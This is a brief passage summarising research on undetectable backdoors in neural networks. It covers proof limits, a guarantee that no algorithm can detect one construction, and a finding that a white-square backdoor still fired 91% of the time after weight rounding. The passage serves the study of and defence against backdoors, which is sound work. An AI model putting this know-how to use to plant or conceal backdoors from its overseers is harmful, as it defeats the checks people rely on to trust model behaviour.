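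*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which are very unlike trained language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for its own construction, that no algorithm can detect the backdoor however much computing power it has.

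The 2022 paper concludes that researchers should also look for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them first. Rounding the weights would be convenient because developers already do it, but the white-square backdoor still worked 91% of the time after rounding had badly degraded the classifier.
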